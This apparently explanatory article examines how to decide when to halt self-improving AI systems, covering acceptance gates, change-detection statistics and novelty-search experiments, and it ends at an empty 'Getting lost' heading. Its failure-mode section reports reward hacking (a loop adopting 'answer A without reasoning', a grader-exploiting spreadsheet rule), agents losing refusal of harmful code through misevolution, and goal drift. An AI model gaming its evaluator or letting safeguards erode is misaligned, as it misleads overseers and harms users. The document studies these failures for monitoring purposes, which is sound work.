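# Telling productive exploration apart from pathological drift in self-improving systems

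## The problem of deciding when a self-improving system should be halted

A self-improving system is a computer program that changes parts of itself, tests the changed version and keeps some of the changes. The part that changes is often a file of written instructions, but it may also be program code, a memory of past tasks, or the weights (the learned numbers) of a neural network. A run can produce large gains, but it can also waste its budget or leave the system worse than it was. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. However, it finds that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, so we can't assume that a run that starts well will continue to improve the system.

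Most operators set a limit in advance, either a number of rounds or a computing budget, and run the system until it is reached, as Yin, Liu and Qi observe in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026). Such a limit ignores how the run is going. A rule that took this into account would have to distinguish productive exploration from pathological drift, and the two can look alike while they are happening. Productive exploration is change that leads, immediately or later, to results the users value, even if scores fall along the way. Pathological drift is lasting change that serves no purpose or does harm, whether it arises by chance or because the score rewards it.

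### One turn of the loop

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes a convenient example because it changes only one instruction file. The agent is a language model whose weights stay frozen, and it receives the file with every task.

In each round, the agent works through a batch of tasks, 40 by default, and a checker scores each attempt. A second model, the optimiser, reads the failures and successes in small groups and proposes adding, deleting or replacing rules in the agent's instructions. (In several of the runs, GPT-5.5 was both agent and optimiser, so it was in effect rewriting its own instructions.) The program merges and ranks the proposals and applies only the top few, at most four by default. The edited instructions are called the candidate, and the current ones the incumbent. The agent then tries the candidate on a separate set of tasks. If the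 candidate scores strictly higher than the incumbent, it takes over. Otherwise, the program discards it and shows the failed edits to the optimiser in later rounds so that it can avoid repeating them.

Yin and colleagues express the usual form of this cycle in symbols. Let θₜ₋₁ be the incumbent at the start of round t, θ′ₜ the candidate, and L the share of a fixed set of validation tasks that a version solves. The "greedy" rule sets θₜ = θ′ₜ if L(θ′ₜ) > L(θₜ₋₁), and otherwise keeps θₜ = θₜ₋₁. This rule is an acceptance gate, which determines whether one candidate replaces the incumbent, whereas a stopping rule determines whether there should be a round t + 1 at all.

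Gates vary considerably in strictness. The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) accepts a candidate if its score falls by no more than 0.03 on either of two task sets and its cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's, and it sends gains above 0.3 to a human for review. At the lax end, *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes methods that save a new instruction document if it is nonempty and differs from the old one, without separately testing its performance.

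The evaluation signal is the score the loop uses, and a fresh test is one the loop never sees. SkillOpt keeps a test fresh by splitting its tasks into three sets, one to supply experience, one for the gate, and one used only for the final report. In the coding loop of *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), development scores are available during the run and held-out scores only afterwards. This protects the held-out scores, but anyone deciding mid-run whether to halt must do so without the better measurement. If a stopping rule uses the fresh test every round and the result affects which version is chosen, the test gradually stops being fresh.

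### Optimisation without a finishing line

An agent that solves every task on its test cannot raise its score any further, so the run can end. Most runs never reach that point. For many tasks, nobody knows the highest achievable score, so a flat score may mean either that the system has reached its limit or that it has not yet found the next improvement.

Open-ended systems lack even a nominal end. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation in which language-model agents gather energy, reproduce and leave texts for one another on a shared grid, describes a process as open-ended if it has no predefined terminal objective and keeps producing new things. Biological evolution and science are the standard examples. Researchers disagree about the definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer,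 for whom the system's output must be both novel and learnable. *TerraLingua* argues that most definitions require researchers to name in advance the dimensions along which novelty will appear, although nobody can fully anticipate them. Stopping rules face the same problem, since somebody has to choose what to measure before the run starts.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, falls somewhere in between. It is tested on ordinary benchmarks with a maximum score of 100 per cent, but it keeps an archive of all versions that still run and can still edit code, and any of them may become the parent of the next. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 iterations, but this result does not show that 80 was the right place to stop.

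### How a run goes wrong

The mildest failure is stagnation. In a SkillOpt run on SearchQA, a question-answering test, Yin and colleagues found that performance improved during the first few rounds and then levelled off, but the loop continued to round 40. It had used about 2.2 million tokens (word fragments) by round 4 and almost 26 million by the end.

A flat score is weak evidence of stagnation, though. When a greedy gate rejects a candidate, the incumbent's score doesn't change, so the curve looks the same whether the rejected candidates were hopeless or nearly good enough. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, the same researchers saw scores appear to plateau and then rise again as late as round 11 of 16. *Rehearse* (2026) describes one cause of a real plateau, the confidence cliff, in which the model's judgements about what to try next become firmer but less reliable as an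 automated research loop accumulates successes.

A run can also churn, accepting change after change without improving. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, put small language models through a prompt-editing loop that reused the same 40 questions every round, with a greedy gate that accepted any change that raised the score. When no real improvement was available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate pool of 120 questions, 72 to 100 per cent of those changes brought no gain, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points. With only 40 questions, one lucky answer raises the score by 2.5 points, which is enough to cause a false accept, where the gate accepts a change that brings no real gain.

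Evaluator exploitation, also known as reward hacking, raises the evaluation signal without improving performance on the task. Yin and colleagues observed the clearest case in a run on multiple-choice mathematics. At round 16, the loop accepted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning. The benchmark's correct answers were unevenly distributed across the answer letters, and accuracy rose sharply.

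Other cases are less clear. SkillOpt learned a spreadsheet rule that tells the agent to write computed values into the cells when the grader reads only values, even if the task mentions formulas. Yang and colleagues count this as useful procedure, and it is useful for their benchmark, but a user who wanted a working formula would call it a defect.

The size of a score increase is also a weak guide to whether a system should be halted. On OfficeQA, a test of questions about documents, a single accepted edit raised the score from 33.1 to 72.1 per cent, apparently by adding sensible advice about sources, units and rounding. A rule that sends large gains to a human, like the one in *Infinity Machine*, would have flagged that edit as readily as an exploit. The grader's standards can also change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026)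 cites work in which model-written code reviews grew more favourable while the code got worse.

Losing variety harms a self-improving system later, because later improvements would have come from the alternatives it lost. Its score may look healthy in the meantime. If a system learns from its own output and that output replaces older data, rare patterns disappear, starting with the rarest. Pu and colleagues also point to a study in which single-attempt accuracy rose while answers became less diverse and transferred less well to other tasks.

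The last failure concerns safeguards that the score does not measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent draw strategies from its own past work over three rounds of software repair. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests before the three rounds. Afterwards, with its accumulated strategies in view, it refused 54.4 per cent, although no adversary had interfered with it.

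Testing on new questions exposes churn, because luck on one set of questions does not carry over to another. It would probably not expose the "answer A" instruction if the new questions came from the same lopsided benchmark. Even with new questions, a test of coding skill does not show whether an agent still refuses harmful requests.

### What "drift" means

"Drift" has different meanings in the fields that study these failures. In evolutionary biology, neutral drift is change that builds up by chance among variants that do equally well, so selection favors none of them. The counterpart in a self-improving loop is change that builds up because the gate does not distinguish it from improvement. With a tolerance of 0.03, like the one in *Infinity Machine*, ten successive losses of 0.02 could all pass if each version is compared only with the one just before it.

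Engineers who maintain deployed models usually use "drift" to mean a change in the data. The model stays the same while the customers, prices or questions it handles change. In a self-improving system, the model and the data can change at the same time. Pu and colleagues describe experiments with four drifting streams of tasks, in which edits to shared prompts or workspaces interfered with earlier or unseen tasks.

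Safety researchers use "drift" for a change in an agent's goals or behaviour. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from a baseline when the agent faces competing goals, or after it has pursued some other goal as a means to an end. An agent can drift within one long session without being modified. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found that recent agents running a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal well under pressure, but often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. This matters for self-improving systems because many pass notes and memories from one version to the next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adopts the term "misevolution" from Shao and colleagues for behavioural drift that arises through such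 ordinary development, without an attacker.

Pathological drift can involve any of these. But change in the data is not in itself a fault of the system, and neutral drift is often harmless, so a drift alarm alone is not a reason to halt the system.

### Two ways to be wrong

A stopping rule has two possible actions, and the run has two possible characters.

| | The run is productive | The run is pathological |
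|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | False halt: the later success never happens | Correct halt |
| **Continue** | Correct continuation | Missed failure: the waste or damage goes on |

Operating records will understate false halts because nobody sees what a halted run would have reached, whereas missed failures tend to come to light eventually through a bad product or a large bill. The only direct evidence about false halts comes from experiments in which someone lets a run continue after the rule would have ended it.

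A run can also fit more than one column. The mathematics run that ended in "answer A" was productive early on, when it made a real improvement, and pathological later. An operator who stores old versions can halt such a run and return to the good version, and can restart a run that was halted too soon. The harm from each error depends heavily on whether the operator can restore old versions.

### Six scores

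Suppose a loop produces these scores, out of 100, for its current version after each of six rounds:

60, 62, 61, 58, 57, 57

A strict greedy gate would not produce this series on a fixed test without noise, so we assume the loop keeps weaker versions for a while. In one possible continuation, run A, the next scores are 59, 66, 71 and 75. In another, run B, they are 56, 57, 55 and 56, and the system never recovers.

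A rule that halts after three rounds without a new best score ends both runs at round 5. This avoids the remaining rounds of run B but loses the 75 in run A. If the limit is six rounds instead, run A continues because it reaches 66 in round 8, just in time, and run B goes on for three more rounds. But choosing six relies on hindsight, since that limit would also have failed if the recovery had come one round later. The two histories are identical at round 6, so any fixed rule that uses only the scores must treat both runs the same way and be wrong about one of them.

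Such a rule is in effect a forecast. Let p be the share of runs with this history that go on to reach 75, and assume for simplicity that the others gain nothing. Halting returns the best version so far, which scored 62. Continuing therefore gains 13p points on average, which is 1.3 points if one run in ten reaches 75 and 6.5 if half do. Anyone who halts the run is betting that this gain is worth less than the rounds it would take. Someone who writes the rule "stop after three rounds without improvement" is making the same bet, even if they never thought about p.

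On a test of 100 independent questions, a score near 60 has a standard error of about five points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049), so the whole decline from 62 to 57 could be due to chance. A larger test would show whether the system had got worse, but not whether it would later get better.

The missing information may be something the total score doesn't show. Perhaps version six in run A fails ten tasks that version two solved but solves five of a kind that no earlier version could, while version six in run B has simply lost five, which leaves both with the same total. The information may also not exist yet. If run A recovers because the optimiser happens to propose a good edit in round 7, then nothing about the system at round 6 distinguishes it from run B, and no detector could tell them apart at that point.

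Recoveries of this sort occur. In the SWE-bench run of the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the lineage of the best final agent dropped below the parent's score at iterations 4 and 56, then produced a version better than all its predecessors. This is weak evidence about p, because the lineage was singled out for its success and excludes the branches that dipped and never recovered.

A more general reason for caution about current scores is that the agent with the top score today may not produce the strongest successors, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes. According to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the design of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another self-modifying coding agent, rests on a similar finding, that a version's own benchmark result is a poor guide to how good its later offspring will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores whole lines of descent.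 Novelty search, an older method, ignores the score and rewards behaviour unlike anything tried before.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several fields offer evidence on whether any signal can predict if a declining run will recover. Statistical theory can guarantee how often an alarm will sound when nothing is wrong, but only under assumptions about what a healthy run looks like. Search and artificial-life experiments can let a run continue through a long decline and record what happens. This makes them the best source on stepping stones (poor results that lead to later good ones), though their mazes and simulated creatures differ greatly from a coding agent. Training experiments on neural networks provide complete learning curves, including both temporary setbacks and lasting damage.

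Controlled experiments on self-editing agents come closest to the decision of whether to halt a system, because researchers can audit each change on questions kept out of the loop. So far many are small: ZayxShawn used models of at most three billion parameters and five repetitions per condition. Monitoring of deployed systems covers real users and real changes in the data, but the true outcomes often arrive late, and hardly anyone runs the halted and the continued system side by side. Case reports can establish that a particular failure happened and what it looked like beforehand, but not how often it happens, since nobody writes up the runs that looked just as bad and then recovered.

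## The statistics of alarms: false alarms against late detection

The theory of change detection grew out of factory quality control, where an inspector measures a stream of parts and has to decide when the machine making them has gone wrong. Waiting for more evidence makes the inspector less likely to stop a healthy machine, but it also lets more defective parts through. Statisticians have worked out how long detection is delayed when false alarms are limited to a given rate, and in the simplest cases they have proved that no method can do better. Most of their results apply to self-improving systems, but these systems need a different definition of a healthy process.

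### Looking too often

Suppose an operator tests after every round whether the system has got worse, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the system is healthy. If the system stays healthy and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without an alarm is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The operator therefore has about a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

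If each test pools the new data with the old, successive results resemble one another, so the total error grows more slowly, but it still grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound that should have been wrong 10 per cent of the time. When they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they recomputed it as the data came in, up to 1,000 observations, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10 per cent.

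An obvious correction is to divide the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm among the rounds, which leaves 0.05 per cent for each of 100 rounds. The threshold for an alarm then rises from 1.64 standard errors to 3.29. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 60 has a standard error of about five points, so it would have to fall 16 points below a known baseline, instead of 8, to raise an alarm. An operator who doesn't know how many rounds there will be has to spread the 5 per cent over an endless series, so later rounds get less and less of it. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections make real changes much harder to detect, because they don't account for the overlap between the tests.

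### Adding up small declines

Judging each round separately also wastes information, since five slightly bad rounds in a row are stronger evidence than one. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up. Page's method is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and the version that looks for a fall is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0.

Here dₜ is the distance of round t's score below the baseline, in standard deviations. The alarm sounds when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the reference value k each round pulls the sum back towards zero while the system is healthy. Not letting the sum fall below zero stops a run of good rounds from hiding a later decline. The best k is half the shift one wants to detect, according to Bourazas's university lectures *Statistical Process Control* (2026), so the common choice of 0.5 is best for detecting a shift of one standard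 deviation.

The six scores in the earlier example were 60, 62, 61, 58, 57 and 57. With a baseline of 60 and a standard deviation of five points, they fall 0, −0.4, −0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 standard deviations below the baseline. With k = 0.5, the sum stays at zero through round 4, then rises to 0.1 and 0.2. A typical threshold is 4 or 5, so this decline is far from triggering an alarm. If the score stayed at 57, the sum would grow by 0.1 per round and take nearly 40 more rounds to pass 4.

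### What fewer false alarms cost

Two averages describe a detector's performance. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection delay is the expected number of observations between a real change and the alarm. The software company SAS publishes standard tables of both for CUSUM, which include these values for a one-sided chart with k = 0.5:

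| Threshold h | Average run length, no change | Delay after a shift of one standard deviation | Delay after a shift of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51.3 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection of the larger shift by only two observations. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per observation on average, so it takes two more observations to rise one more unit. In a healthy process the sum tends to fall, so each extra unit of threshold makes a false alarm much less likely. For the smaller shift, the same increase in threshold delays detection by 11 observations, because subtracting k leaves the sum with almost no upward drift.

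These figures suit a factory that measures thousands of parts, but a self-improving run may last only 40 or 80 rounds, and a delay of eight rounds is a large part of it. Asking 400 questions per round instead of 100 halves the standard error, so the same five-point fall becomes a shift of two standard deviations. At h = 4 the SAS table then gives a delay of 3.3 rounds. The operator detects the fall sooner but uses about 1,300 questions to do so instead of 840.

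Early false alarms are also common, so it is a mistake to read the average run length as a safe period. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high. By this approximation, a healthy run of 100 rounds has about a 26 per cent chance of a false alarm at h = 4 (1 − e^(−100/335)) and about 10 per cent at h = 5. Both are far lower than 99.4 per cent, but an operator with many runs would still halt quite a few good ones.

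All these numbers assume independent observations. Bourazas describes a chart designed for an average run length of 200, which drops to 38 if each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. Scores from a self-improving loop are probably correlated in this way, since each version inherits most of its instructions from the last and often faces the same questions. An operator who took the threshold from a textbook would then get several times as many false alarms as expected.

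### Two definitions of the best detector

A detector that reacts faster to one kind of change may react more slowly to another, so "best" needs a definition. The two classical definitions differ in what they assume about when the change will occur.

Gary Lorden's 1971 formulation assumes nothing about when the change occurs. The best detector is the one with the smallest worst-case delay among all those with an average run length of at least γ. If ν is the time of the change and T the time of the alarm, this delay is the average of T − ν (counted as zero if the alarm comes first) for the worst possible ν and the least helpful data before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was the first worst-case theory of change detection, and Lorden showed that CUSUM is nearly optimal under it when γ is large. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) credits George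 Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ. Both proofs assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

For large γ, the smallest achievable delay is about log γ / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, 18 for half a standard deviation and 74 for a quarter. Because the delay grows with the inverse square of the shift, a slow decline takes many observations to detect under any rule that keeps false alarms rare.

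Albert Shiryaev's formulation, from the 1960s, assigns a probability distribution to the time of the change instead. In the usual version, a healthy system has the same chance ρ of going wrong in every round. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives an updated probability that the change has already happened, and the alarm sounds when this passes a threshold. With ρ = 5 per cent, and three observations that are each four times as likely after a change as before it, the probability rises to 17, then 52, then 83 per cent. Xie and colleagues state the goal as the shortest average delay for a given limit on the probability of a false alarm. One can also minimise the probability of a false alarm plus c times the expected delay, where c is the weight given to one round of delay relative to a false alarm.

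This second version is closer to what an operator wants, because it weighs a lost success against wasted rounds. But it requires a value for ρ, and a new kind of self-improving system has no record from which to estimate one. Lorden's formulation avoids the need for ρ by assuming the worst case. Neither formulation addresses whether a system that has declined will recover, since both take the change as given and deal only with detecting it.

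### Evidence as winnings

CUSUM needs a model of the data before and after the change, while betting tests need much less. Betting tests also deal directly with the widespread problem of repeated looks at the data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

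A betting test measures the evidence against a hypothesis by the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against it. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each observation, places a bet that would not make money on average if the hypothesis were true. Each observation multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, and the gambler stakes the result on the next one. If the wealth grows large, either the gambler has been very lucky or the hypothesis is false.

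Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give a bet for testing any claim that an average is at most μ. It multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(Z − μ), where Z is the outcome and λ sets the size of the stake. For the hypothesis that an agent fails at most 10 per cent of its tasks, μ is 0.1, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With λ = 2, each failure multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each success by 0.8. At a true failure rate of 10 per cent the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair, and at any lower rate the gambler loses on average. If the first six tasks are a failure, a success, two failures, a success and another failure, the wealth goes from 1 to 2.8, 2.2, 6.3, 17.6, 14.0 and 39.3.

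Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only such bets has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20. No quitting plan can raise the average final wealth above 1, because none of the bets is favourable. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than one in twenty, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. So if the hypothesis is true, an operator who rejects it when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever doing so.

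Ville's inequality makes repeated looks safe because its 5 per cent limit covers the whole future of the game. The operator can check after every task, stop early, or carry on past the planned end without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5 per cent. The one strict condition is that the gambler must choose each bet before seeing its outcome. Observations need not be independent, provided that each bet is fair or unfavourable given everything that came before.

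The size of the stake determines which changes the test can detect. If the true failure rate is 30 per cent, the bet above multiplies the wealth by about 1.17 per task in the long run, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 20 tasks. At a failure rate of 15 per cent the hypothesis is still false, but the typical wealth shrinks because the stake is too large for such a small advantage. With a smaller stake (λ near 0.56) the wealth would grow, but it would take roughly 245 tasks to reach 20. A gambler who doesn't know the size of the change can split the initial wealth among several stakes, or adjust the stake as results come in. Ramdas and colleagues warn against staking everything, since a wealth of zero can't recover however strong the later evidence is.

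### Restarting the bet

A betting test suits a hypothesis that is either true or false from the start. If a system works well for a long time and then deteriorates, the gambler has lost almost everything by the time the deterioration begins. Suppose the agent fails 5 per cent of its first 100 tasks and 30 per cent after that. With λ = 2, the gambler's wealth falls to about one ten-millionth during the first 100 tasks. The gambler then needs about 125 more tasks to bring that wealth up to 20, while one who started betting at the moment of the change would need about 20 tasks.

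Nobody knows that moment in advance, so Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new bet at every observation, each with a fresh unit of wealth. They then monitor either the sum of all the bets or the largest one. If Lₙ is the factor by which observation n multiplies wealth, the sum follows the simple rule

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

The version with the largest bet replaces Mₙ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₙ₋₁ and 1. When the factors are likelihood ratios, its logarithm follows Page's CUSUM rule, apart from a small difference in where the reset to zero occurs.

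With restarting, we can bound only the average number of observations before a false alarm (the average run length), which is a weaker guarantee than Ville's bound on the chance of any false alarm at all. After n observations the gambler has put in n units, so in a healthy process the average total is at most n, and the same holds at whatever time the operator chooses to stop. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, the total is then at least 1/α, so the average number of observations before a false alarm must also be at least 1/α. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 observations. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, suggest α = 0.001 as a rough guide. In the example, the corresponding threshold of 1,000 would detect the rise to a 30 per cent failure rate after about 45 tasks.

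Shin and colleagues also describe how to recover the stronger guarantee. The gambler gives each new bet a smaller starting wealth, so that the starting amounts never total more than 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm and halting a healthy run is then at most α, but later changes take longer to detect. If the bet that starts at task j gets 1/(j(j + 1)), and α is 0.05, the delay in the example is about 80 tasks for a change at task 100 and 110 for a change at task 1,000.

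### What counts as normal

Each of these guarantees limits alarms while the process is in its normal state. In the classical theory, the normal state is a fixed distribution of measurements, and any departure from it is a change. But a self-improving system is meant to depart from that distribution. A detector sensitive to any change would have raised an alarm at SkillOpt's large and apparently genuine gain on OfficeQA.

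Looking only for falls below the starting score avoids that alarm but misses lost progress. A system that climbs from 60 to 75 and drops back to 62 has lost most of its gain without falling below its baseline. Another option is to estimate the normal state from recent data. Shekhar and Ramdas compare an estimate from the data read forwards with one from the data read backwards, and raise an alarm when the two are incompatible. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also treats cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. Such methods need enough data from before the change to establish what was normal, and Shekhar and Ramdas point out that a change after the first observation is practically undetectable. A self-improving system may change every few rounds, so it may never have a long enough stable period. Even with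 enough data, these methods would respond to improvement and decline alike.

E-detectors handle this better because their normal state can be a class of processes, including ones that keep changing. The operator only has to find a bet that doesn't make money on average against any process in the class. The class can therefore describe how a healthy self-improving system behaves, but the operator has to decide which processes belong in it.

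One option is to define normal as continued improvement. Yin and colleagues require each candidate's expected gain over the incumbent to be at least ε. If X is +1 for a question that only the candidate solves, −1 for one that only the incumbent solves and 0 otherwise, each question multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(ε − X). The gambler makes money when gains fall short of ε, so a large wealth is evidence that the run is no longer worth continuing. With ε = 0.01, a stake of λ = 0.4 and 100 questions, a candidate that matches the incumbent on every question multiplies the wealth by about 1.5. Eight such rounds bring the wealth from a single bet past 20. A candidate that gains four questions and loses four others has the same net gain of zero, but it multiplies the wealth by 0.75, because at a large stake each gained question shrinks the wealth by a larger factor than each lost question increases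 it. At this stake, a run that keeps gaining some questions and losing others can therefore take much longer to trigger an alarm than one whose results don't change, so a smaller or adaptive stake is safer.

With this definition, the test detects stagnation, which a test for falling scores would miss. But "gain" means gain on the evaluation signal, so evaluator exploitation counts as healthy progress. The instruction to answer "A" without reasoning would have reduced the gambler's wealth just as the run went wrong. The test also misses damage that the score doesn't measure, such as a coding agent's growing willingness to write harmful code. The definition also excludes some productive runs. Yin and colleagues take the expectation after the candidate is known, and their guarantee requires every candidate to meet the minimum. A run with nine useless candidates followed by one that gains 20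 points averages two points per round, but it spends nine rounds outside the normal state, so the guaranteed average run length doesn't apply to it.

The other choice is to define normal as staying safe enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's risk (its average loss on some measure, such as errors) exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. The test is designed not to raise an alarm for changes that leave the risk below that limit. This leaves a self-improving system room to explore, since the operator can let scores fall as far as the limit. The measure can also be something the loop does not optimise, such as the rate of harmful compliance, as long as somebody checks the outcomes.

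A risk limit cannot detect stagnation, because a system that does nothing useful for 1,000 rounds stays within it. It also misses losses smaller than the tolerance. These can add up if the baseline moves to each new version, as they can at an acceptance gate. If the baseline stays fixed at the starting version, a system can lose everything it has gained since then without crossing the limit. When the data keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since monitoring began, which can delay the alarm. If the limit is 10 per cent, and a system that made errors on 5 per cent of its first 900 tasks begins to make them on 20 per cent, the running average doesn't reach the limit until 450 tasks later. An e-detector starts a new test at every observation, so that earlier good results don't offset later errors.

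Monitoring gain and risk at the same time gives an operator two sources of false alarms. In the SAS tables, running an upward and a downward chart together at h = 4 cuts the average run length from 335 to 168.

Whether an alarm is false depends on how the normal state is defined. A false alarm occurs while the process is still normal, whereas a false halt ends a run that would have produced something worth the resources it used. In the earlier example, run A recovered after round 6 and run B never did. If the normal state requires a minimum gain, both runs had left it by round 6, so an alarm would have been correct for both, but halting run A would still have been a mistake. If the normal state allows scores down to 55, both runs stay normal throughout, and run B continues until the budget runs out.

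## Search experiments in which worse scores led to better results

Programs in evolutionary computation copy, mutate and select candidate solutions in simulation. Because the runs are simulated and researchers can repeat them dozens of times, they can easily let a declining search continue to see whether it recovers. On some problems, selecting for better scores almost always prevented the search from succeeding.

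### Deception and stepping stones

Evolutionary programs usually rank candidates by an objective function, which scores how close each is to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that this fails when the route to the goal passes through low-scoring stepping stones. A problem is deceptive if following the score leads the search away from those stepping stones. Their example is a woven finger trap, which holds tighter the harder the wearer pulls. The wearer must push both fingers further in to free them, but a score based on how far out the fingers are would penalise that move.

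Deception can make a self-improving system miss a better result in two ways. The acceptance gate may discard the lower-scoring stepping stone that leads to it. If the gate accepts the stepping stone, a stopping rule based on the score may still end the run before the system reaches the better result.

### Selecting for novelty

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, selects parents by how much their behaviour differs from what the search has already produced, without using the objective.

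The researcher first has to choose a behaviour description. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the point where the robot ends up. Two robots with very different neural networks count as the same if they finish in the same place, which keeps the number of distinct behaviours manageable. The program then computes the sparseness of the area around each behaviour x:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

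Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours nearest to x, and ρ is their mean distance from x. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two end points. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 3 units away has a sparseness of (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A second robot whose nearest neighbours finished 10, 11 and 12 units away has a sparseness of about 122. The second robot is more likely to be chosen as a parent, even if it ended farther from the goal.

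The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, which keeps every individual that was novel enough when it first appeared. Without the archive, the search could drift back to places it had left and treat them as new.

Novelty search uses the goal only to check whether a candidate has reached it, and stops when one has. The program can't use novelty to decide when to stop, because robots can keep finishing in slightly different places long after one has solved the maze.

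### Mazes and walking robots

In the maze experiments, a small neural network steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The networks evolved under NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley ran it with three ways of choosing parents: by novelty, by how close the robot finished to the goal, and at random. They kept all other settings the same and tested up to 250,000 robots per run. These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

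| Maze | Novelty | Objective | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and a robot can reach the goal only by a route that first leads away from it. Selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better there than selecting at random. In the medium maze, selecting for closeness worked but needed about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

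Lehman and Stanley compared ways to choose parents and did not test stopping rules. In the hard maze, 37 of the 40 objective-driven runs never succeeded, and the average score changed little after the first 75,000 evaluations. Halting those runs when they stalled would usually have been correct. False halts would have come from stopping novelty-driven runs too early. The successful novelty-driven runs took 35,109 evaluations on average, with a standard deviation of 30,236. A standard deviation so close to the mean suggests a roughly exponential distribution. If so, a budget set at the average would have stopped about 37 per cent of these runs before they succeeded.

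The experiments also suggest what an operator should watch. When Lehman and Stanley used the objective score as the behaviour description, so that a robot counted as novel if it finished at a new distance from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. That description treats all points at the same distance from the goal as identical, even if one is in a dead end and another is on the right path. When they instead used the robot's position on a coarse map of only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as with exact positions but still solved the maze reliably. Even a rough location contains information that the score leaves out. For a coding agent, a comparable description might be which tasks it solves, rather than how many.

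The second experiment used a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Walking needs rhythmic leg movement, but a robot that has just begun to move its legs rhythmically tends to fall over, so it scores poorly on distance. The behaviour description was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for objective-driven search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from objective-driven search walked 6.8 metres. More than 40 per cent of the objective-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

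This result is better evidence against strict acceptance gates than against stopping rules. Individual stepping stones may have scored badly, but even early on, the best distance found so far was higher on average under novelty search. An operator who watched only that figure would have had no particular reason to halt the novelty-driven runs.

### Getting lost

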